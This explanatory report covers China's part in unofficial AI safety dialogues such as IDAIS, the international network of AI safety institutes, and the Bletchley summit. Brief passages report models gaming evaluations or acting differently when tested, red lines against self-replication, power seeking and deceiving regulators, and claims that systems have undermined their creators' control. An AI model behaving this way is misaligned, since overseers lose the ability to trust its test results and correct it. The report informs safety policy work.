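# China in AI safety dialogues and its absence from the international network of AI safety institutes

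## What are track-two dialogues and the network of AI safety institutes?

AI safety is the study of how to evaluate, prevent and reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. International work on it takes place partly in unofficial dialogues, where scientists and policy experts from different countries meet without the power to commit their governments. It also takes place through AI safety institutes, technical bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI systems. Chinese scientists have taken part in the dialogues since at least 2019, but China does not belong to the international network that links the institutes. The network dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

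### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks", a term that goes back to Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who coined "track two diplomacy" in 1981. Track one consists of talks between governments, through ministers, ambassadors or heads of state. A current example is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China began in September 2026, the month President Xi Jinping visited the White House, according to *AISN #82*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

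Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives as its example a China-US dialogue on nuclear strategy that two American research organisations ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. Think-tank scholars and retired officials met there with serving government and military officers.

Track-two dialogues are talks in which governments do not take part. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as track-two talks, and official negotiators completed them.

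In practice, these categories overlap. Officials at track 1.5 meetings usually attend in a private capacity, and scholars may come with something close to instructions from their governments. This overlap is relevant wherever the state owns universities and research academies.

Jennifer Staats, a practitioner interviewed in the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, gives several reasons to hold meetings that can't decide anything. Officials who speak for themselves can go beyond their talking points and test an idea on the other side before it becomes policy. The conversation can be franker still when no officials are present, and the same people can keep meeting for years and come to trust one another. If official talks collapse, the unofficial channel may survive.

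The weakness of track-two dialogues is that someone has to carry their ideas to a government. Rosarie Tucci, another practitioner, calls the ways of doing this "transfer" mechanisms: a confidential briefing, a memo, an opinion article, or a participant whom ministers already listen to. Staats thinks unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process. Their colleague Johnny Walsh says part of the apparent boom in track two comes from applying the label to academic exchanges that always took place. Because NTI hosts such dialogues and USIP's experts have worked in them, their remarks about the dialogues' limits are probably more informative than their praise.

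AI scientists and their supporters look to the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. In 1955, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto asking scientists from East and West to jointly warn the world about nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia (Slaughter and Chehade, 2023). Slaughter and Chehade called for a similar gathering of scientists, technologists and ethicists to agree on a framework for governing AI. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western AI scientists together since 2023, as a similar exchange.

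Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because governments negotiated all of those treaties and had their own reasons to want them. Official, or track-one, talks could also be informal. NTI describes how American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty on a hike near Lake Geneva in 1967.

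Informal discussions between American and Soviet scientists were one of the back channels that helped to defuse nuclear tensions, according to a *Nature* article reproduced in part in Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The article adds that such contacts are now less common. Pugwash has meanwhile taken up AI. Participants in its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* wanted future work to concentrate on practical proposals for verification and transparency, and they listed an AI security summit and an international standard-setting body among the options.

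Organisers of AI dialogues have tried to learn from this history. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research on track-two diplomacy and their own experience to give advice for such events, which they considered a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Gardels argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the standing to check the companies and governments racing to build it. The Pugwash model fits AI less well in this respect, because companies keep much about their strongest models private, and a professor without access to those models may know less about the frontier than the argument requires.

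### What an AI safety institute does

Governments had the same problem and created AI safety institutes (AISIs) to address it. An AISI gives a government its own technical staff, who can examine the most advanced AI models instead of taking the developer's word. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the British AI safety summit of November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, sorts their work into research, testing and guidance. Elizabeth Kelly, then the director of the American institute, wanted each to strengthen the others, with research improving the tests and both improving the advice to companies.

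In late 2024 the more established institutes were still small, with some 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts, and annual budgets of around $10 million. Britain's had a much larger budget, about £50 million. CSIS compares the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings, a scheme that most manufacturers join voluntarily because safety helps sell cars. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but an institute can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it. The American institute relied on companies' commitments to provide their models.

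AISIs take different legal forms. The American institute is part of a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the British one is part of a ministry. South Korea's is in a government-funded research organisation, and Singapore's is a university centre. The European Union's AI Office differs from the others in that it enforces a law, the EU AI Act, as Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a coalition established in February 2025. Britain's institute was renamed the AI Security Institute that month (UK AISI, under either name), and the US AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

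The tests at the centre of this work are called evaluations. At their simplest, they are sets of tasks that testers give a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) refers to safety evaluations, which test whether a system could, for example, help somebody carry out a cyberattack or misuse chemistry or biology.

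To test how well a model answers graduate-level science questions, for example, testers first write down exactly what they want to measure, then look for an existing set of questions that measures it. The questions should be hard enough to distinguish strong models from one another, and the answers should not appear in the model's training data. The testers then settle the wording of the prompts and the scoring rules. They ask the model each question several times because its answers can vary. In an automated evaluation, a program or a second language model marks the answers, and people check a sample of the marks.

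A low score may reflect a flawed test. The model may have misread the instructions, refused to answer, or had too little room to reason. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows its ability at the level the test is meant to capture. If testers overdo it, the setup suits only the questions they practised on. To prevent this, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the questions into separate groups before starting. Testers explore with a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, tune their prompts on roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score. The percentages are rules of thumb. Keeping the groups separate matters more, and *Best Practice* lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes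 in elicitation.

Models also sometimes spoil a result by finding the answers online or exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The company that hosts a model can change its performance too, by running it in a cheaper, less precise form. The practical case for a network is that two competent institutes could test the same model and report different numbers, and a government reading both reports would struggle to tell whether the models or the methods differed.

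### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The Network originated in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the statement at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but did not define "key partners". They said cooperation might include sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations.

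The signatories of the Seoul Statement were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In September 2024 the American government announced a slightly different membership for the Network, with Kenya added and Germany and Italy present only through the European Union. The Seoul Statement does not explain the change.

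The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they committed to work in four areas. They would advance research and share the most relevant results, build common testing practices (possibly with joint tests), and look for shared ways of interpreting test results. The fourth area is inclusion, under which they would engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". Each of the four commitments includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which leaves each member free to decide how much to do.

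Members did not need to have an AI safety institute. The mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and CSIS noted before the meeting that Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create an institute. Australia has since created one, which contributed to the Network's 2026 guide, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

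NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch meeting in San Francisco lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI systems, and the findings of a first joint test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led that test, which used a single foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt). Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the test as a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to start working out how to run a test across borders.

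Just over a year later, in early December 2025, the Network's members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of 9 December, attributes the name change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

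Britain and the United States describe the purpose of the renamed network differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described trust as the foundation of progress. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States aims for technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", which is directly relevant to China's position.

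The technical results of the San Diego meeting appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points on which the members agree. Most are standard scientific practice, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, publishing enough for others to repeat it, and stating the uncertainty of the results. A less obvious point is that evaluations should take account of language and culture, because a model's safeguards may work differently across them. Participants could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to publish about a method when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

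The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, with industry and civil society groups. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the completion of the Network's first best-practice guide, which contains the advice on dividing up test questions. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Although Britain coordinates the Network, the guide draws heavily on American work. It explicitly builds on existing guidance, most notably a NIST document on automated evaluations, which it cites repeatedly.

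It covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and gives no advice on building new ones or interpreting the results. It also leaves out adversarial attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, studies of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps a person do more than an internet search would. These tests and studies would provide much of what a government worried about severe harm would most want to know. The members say they will next work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

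Three institutes took up questions left over from February. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test should match the setting in which people will use the whole product. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent testers. The Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive material such as test data on biological or cyber threats. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform. All of this is on public websites, so laboratories in China can read it too.

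The Network has little formal structure. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join or for making decisions, and thought it was more accurately described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. CSIS found that its members shared responsibility equally by default and acted by consensus or by opting in. Both descriptions are two years old, and the coordinator's role has since added a little structure. The British notices of December 2025 and July 2026 list the ten members but give no procedure for admitting another.

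American officials called the ten the "initial" members in 2024, which suggested that they expected more, but none has joined since. As of early December 2026, the members appear to have announced neither another meeting since Seoul nor any change in the list. Some members cooperate in pairs. In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Network's founding documents contain no rule that excludes China and no procedure by which it or any other country could apply.

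## How have Chinese scientists taken part in unofficial dialogues?

Chinese scientists helped found the best-known unofficial talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. All four signed the statement of the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026.

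### How a dialogue works

The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the meetings. Heide and two others wrote the 2023 advice on how to run such events. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group that acted as its fiscal sponsor. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs, so its funds presumably come from donors and partner institutions.

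The meetings have had different partners in different places. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, co-hosted the second meeting, and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, offered its building in Venice for the third. The partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

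The signatory lists in IDAIS's record of its first four meetings suggest that hosts bring their own staff. Three leaders of BAAI signed in Beijing, and two researchers from each of the Shanghai partners signed in Shanghai. The share of signatories from Chinese institutions rose from four of 19 at the first meeting to 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Each list also includes a few organisers, and one signatory was a doctoral student in Zurich, so the term "senior scientists" does not fit everyone who signed.

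Scientists can attend these dialogues without signing the joint statements. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the first meeting, held over three days at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but only some of them signed the statement, according to *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), a notice from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory.

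Participants draft their statements quickly. In Beijing they agreed on one after a day of discussion, though they probably had some text prepared beforehand. According to FAR.AI's announcement *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants in Venice spent the first half of the event on the text and then presented it to policy experts.

The version of the Venice statement that Gardels printed in the Berggruen Institute's magazine differs from the official one in several places, two of them important. It calls for safety research funds that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development, where the official text has "a significant fraction". It also calls for developers to show a low probability of harm in an explainable way, where the official text calls for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.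 Gardels was probably working from an earlier draft. If so, the signatories weakened the funding demand in the final text and asked developers for stricter proof of safety.

The signatories then take the text to influential people. On the second day in Beijing, they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), again the organisers' account. In Venice the guests included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee that writes AI standards.

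The Shanghai participants again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has become the best-known scientist to warn about AI, also had a separate meeting with Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao was there too. The official summary does not reveal which risks they discussed, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.)

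The organisers mention no comparable session with serving American officials in their accounts of these meetings. The scientists therefore seem to have had easier access to the Chinese government than to the American one, at least at the meetings themselves. This does not show whether officials acted on what they heard. Zhang has said that many governments, "including China", used the statements as a reference for policy, but as one of the founders he is not an independent source.

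### Five meetings and their demands

The Oxford signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park. They wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Besides the four conveners, the signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman. Western signatories included Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

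The signatories, whose full text appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, asked governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make frontier developers submit to independent audits. They called for "clear red lines", limits that no AI system may cross, and for the immediate shutdown of every copy of a system that crosses one, but did not say where the lines should be. They asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and proposed "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions". A year later, governments launched a network of that kind that did not include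 China.

In Beijing, in March 2024, the scientists drew the lines. Hinton signed this time. So did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who directs a security centre at Tsinghua, and the governance scholar Xue Lan. Chinese companies appeared on the list for the first time, through Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The five limits in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are:

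- **Replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
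- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, while the limit on power seeking applies only to what it does. A model that could mount a serious cyberattack would therefore breach the limit even if it never mounted one. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" would each need a test and a numerical threshold before anyone could enforce the limits. The signatories asked researchers to work out such tests before any model came close to a limit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not breach the limits.

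To enforce a global standard, the signatories proposed that countries open their markets to another country's AI companies only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met the standard. No government had accepted anything like that for AI, and the demand would be awkward for both China and the United States.

The Venice meeting of September 2024 addressed how rival countries could check each other's compliance with red lines, which are worth little without such checks. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Fu, Xue and Zeng joined remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic.

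IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each country set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is getting close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the design is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before training or deployment continued. Monitoring would continue after release, because a model's interactions with users and other AI systems may create risks that no test before release would find.

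The Venice signatories also wanted research into verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm another's safety claims without seeing its secrets. A government might first use such methods to check a company's test results, and later to check whether another country had declared its large training runs. The signatories listed possible tools, including independent audits, software that records what developers did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Most of these did not exist in usable form, so the signatories asked for money to develop them.

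The scientists praised the new AI safety institutes and asked governments to fund them properly. They also called for an international body where national AI safety authorities would meet, agree on minimum precautions and plan for emergencies. The Network, which first met ten weeks later, is much looser than the body they proposed.

By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the scientists also worried that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something other than what its developers intended, might defeat the tests. The signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. If a model can deceive the people testing it, good test results are weak evidence that it is safe. So besides evaluation and monitoring, the signatories asked for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate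 the standards, and research into systems that are safe by design.

Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Zhang, Russell, Fu and Xue all signed, as did Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese model developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Concordia AI observed that much of the content was familiar but that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. That description is true of losing control of AI but less true of misuse, since the Oxford signatories had already complained in 2023 that anyone could easily get around the safety filters of the time.

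The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned almost entirely to misuse. Participants drafted and signed their statement over the three days, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua IIIS, the institute that Yao leads. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories forecast that within a year, people or groups with very little capacity of their own would be able to use some cyberattack methods that only states had possessed. They expected some damage regardless of what governments did.

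They based the forecast on what frontier systems could already do. These systems could finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They wrote that in two years the systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level biology experts to outperforming them at designing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. By mid-2025 the systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

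The demands were more practical than before. On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability levels that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact to back this up because they did not think voluntary promises were enough. They also wanted defenders to get early access to strong models so they could repair their systems first. On biology, they wanted governments to make DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, and developers of open-weight models to look into removing the most dangerous biological material from training data. The signatories regarded delay as particularly important for open-weight models because nobody can recall one after its release.

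Under the wording of the Beijing statement, some of the systems described in the London statement may already cross the red line on cyberattacks. The London signatories did not raise this point, and their statement does not use the term "red lines" or call for a fixed share of research spending. They asked the leading countries, "the US and China in particular", to build their own capacity to evaluate models and to share information about threats. These steps are much more modest than the international body proposed in the Venice statement, but governments could take them much sooner.

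The Chinese and English versions differ in places. The English version describes trillions of dollars and millions of lives as at stake, while the Chinese version gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translation error, but a series meant to lay the ground for international agreements will need to catch such errors.

### Security experts and other channels

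Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019, before IDAIS began. It draws more on people who have worked on foreign policy and defence than IDAIS does. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, and R. David Edelman, who advised it on technology, know the dialogue well. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), they drew on seven years of experience in it to discuss why talks should continue despite the rivalry and whether the two governments would resume their own.

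People like this usually know more than computer scientists about how governments behave in a crisis, and less about how a model works. The subjects have been converging, though. Hass and Edelman also discussed AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, which had been the whole agenda of the IDAIS meeting in London a few months earlier. Some people also take part in both kinds of dialogue. Fu Ying, who signed three of the IDAIS statements, directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Her deputy there, Xiao Qian, argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that sustained dialogue is a strategic necessity. Xiao thinks it could help the two countries manage shared risks and keep competition over AI from turning into a crisis, though she does not expect it to end the rivalry.

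The same Tsinghua centre co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, along with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, another Tsinghua institute and two groups at Oxford. Participants came from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Little about workshops like this becomes public, so the published statements of IDAIS probably give a lopsided picture of unofficial talks.

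The usual count of these dialogues is 12. It comes from Concordia AI, and Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied the subject at the research organisation GovAI, quoted it in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in September 2026. It covers track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West as a whole, not only those between Chinese and Americans. Kimmel quotes it without a breakdown, and it does not show how often each group meets or whether anyone important listens to them.

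### Who is missing, and who speaks for whom

Few people from companies have taken part. Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and Anthropic have each had one or two people on the IDAIS lists, and nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. The company signatories were mostly founders, chief executives or heads of research, and few were engineers who train and test the models day to day. The shortage of engineers weakens the statements where they depend on technical detail, such as whether removing dangerous biology from training data would work at the scale of a real product.

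A company's leaders may care about AI safety even if the company is absent from the dialogues. Xiao notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Tang Jie of Zhipu have both recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation. Tang has also gone beyond dialogue by signing a public appeal that most of the leading Western campaign groups on AI risk support. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists him and Brian Tse among the initial names.

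No serving member of the Chinese or American government signed the first four statements, and no signatory listed a military post. But Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, a member of the Network, signed statements on AI governance alongside Chinese scientists in both Beijing and Venice. The Chinese signatories closest to government were two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), who signed in Shanghai. CAICT is a state think tank that helps write China's AI standards and tests models.

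This makes it harder to say whether the Chinese participants speak for themselves. Nearly all the academics among them work for public universities or state-backed institutes, and Fu spent her career in diplomacy. Tsinghua advertises the IDAIS statements on its websites, which it would hardly do if the authorities objected. President Xi Jinping has also come to use similar language. In a speech in July 2026, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called for preventing a loss of control over AI and for stronger testing throughout a system's life. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI.)

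The timing and content of the statements suggest that the scientists were not simply repeating an official position. Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed a warning about AI escaping human control almost three years before that speech. Chinese signatories have also asked for international audits of national rules, for outside inspectors with access to developers' staff and records, and for delays to open-weight releases, which could hold back China's own companies.

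The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not cover censorship, American controls on chip exports or military uses of AI. The London statement's focus on "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals, suits both governments because it implicates neither. Most plausibly, the Chinese scientists mean what they sign, and they and their Western colleagues choose subjects on which a Chinese professor can safely sign a statement. Some closeness to the Chinese government is useful in a channel meant to reach it, but a Tsinghua scientist's signature is not a promise from that government.

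### The critics' case

American sceptics make much the same point but draw a harsher conclusion. Their case, as Kimmel sets it out, is mainly against official talks. They argue that China has an incentive to give up very little, and can use long discussions to look responsible while holding off binding rules. They point to slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier promises on cyber theft and trade, and to Chinese companies' distillation of American models (training their own models on the American models' outputs). They also doubt that the two countries mean the same thing by the same words. When Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's own technology from foreigners as much as protecting users from harm. One could also object that unofficial talks require even less of Beijing, because the scientists cannot commit it to anything.

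To address the problem of trust, the organisers and other signatories of the Venice statement asked governments to treat safety as a field for cooperation, separate from the contest over who builds the most capable AI. They pointed out that verification methods both sides trusted had made international agreements possible before, despite political tension. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's security centre makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how an independent checker could test a system without seeing its weights or trade secrets, and concedes that verification will never remove politics entirely. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of naivety, but it remains a research plan until somebody builds and tests the methods. The dialogues have done more to solve the problem of vocabulary, since a list of five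 prohibited things in two languages is harder to misunderstand than the word "controllable".

Kimmel accepts many of the sceptics' complaints but still favours talks on risks that threaten both countries. To examine the disagreement, he polled people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and others involved in track-two (unofficial) work on AI safety. Both groups rated 12 possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5, first for value and then for the chance of real progress.

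The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former negotiators gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track-two participants were more hopeful about nearly everything. The poll was too small and informal to show which group is right. People who join unofficial dialogues presumably already believe in them, while the negotiators remember hotlines that nobody answered and talks that China suspended over Taiwan. But the negotiators' experience is mostly of other subjects, and the scientists had chosen several of the topics that ranked highest on combined value and feasibility, such as biological threats and the danger from non-state actors, for London five months earlier.

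## What part has China had in the AI summits and their scientific reports?

China has taken part in all four AI summits that governments have held since 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. It signed the main declaration at every one except Seoul, but has stayed out of the narrower agreements on testing models and setting risk thresholds. It has helped with most of the scientific reports that came out of the summits or appeared alongside them.

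### Britain's invitation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first AI summit in June 2023. Britain initially described it as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, and took months to decide what part China would have. Britain was keen to invite China, but Japan objected that it was too early, according to a Nikkei report relayed by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

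Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, defended the invitation at the United Nations that September. He told the Financial Times that he did not think meaningful multilateralism was possible without engaging China. Sunak was more cautious a week before the summit. He said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying" to engage all the leading AI powers, but conceded that he could not be certain China would come.

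Much of the criticism came from Sunak's own Conservative Party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, also quoted Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, who thought the policy smelled of appeasement. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher line on Beijing, broadly welcomed the invitation. He saw a risk that China would find out what others were doing and then go its own way, yet he still thought it wrong to shut China out before the conversation had started.

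The British plan partly addressed Seely's worry by inviting Chinese officials to the first day only and reserving the second for like-minded countries. The arrangement drew criticism in China. Observers quoted in the Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) took the invitation as proof of China's importance but doubted that a summit with an exclusionary agenda would achieve much.

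### Two days at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. The official guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, which sent Brian Tse. It omits Tsinghua University, although two Tsinghua professors had just convened the first IDAIS meeting. It also omits Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was then China's closest equivalent to ChatGPT.

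Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice in governing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. He also referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. In that document, China supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and holding talks on an international AI institution, provided the talks take place within the United Nations.

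Other parts of the speech reflected the rivalry with Washington. Wu said that all countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation quoted by Reuters. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as an allusion to American restrictions on chip exports, which Raimondo's department had tightened on 17 October. Drexel also noted that Wu had defended the open release of AI models, a practice that benefits China. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quoted him as warning against the idea that the two countries were "coming together on AI".

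That day China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. They also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

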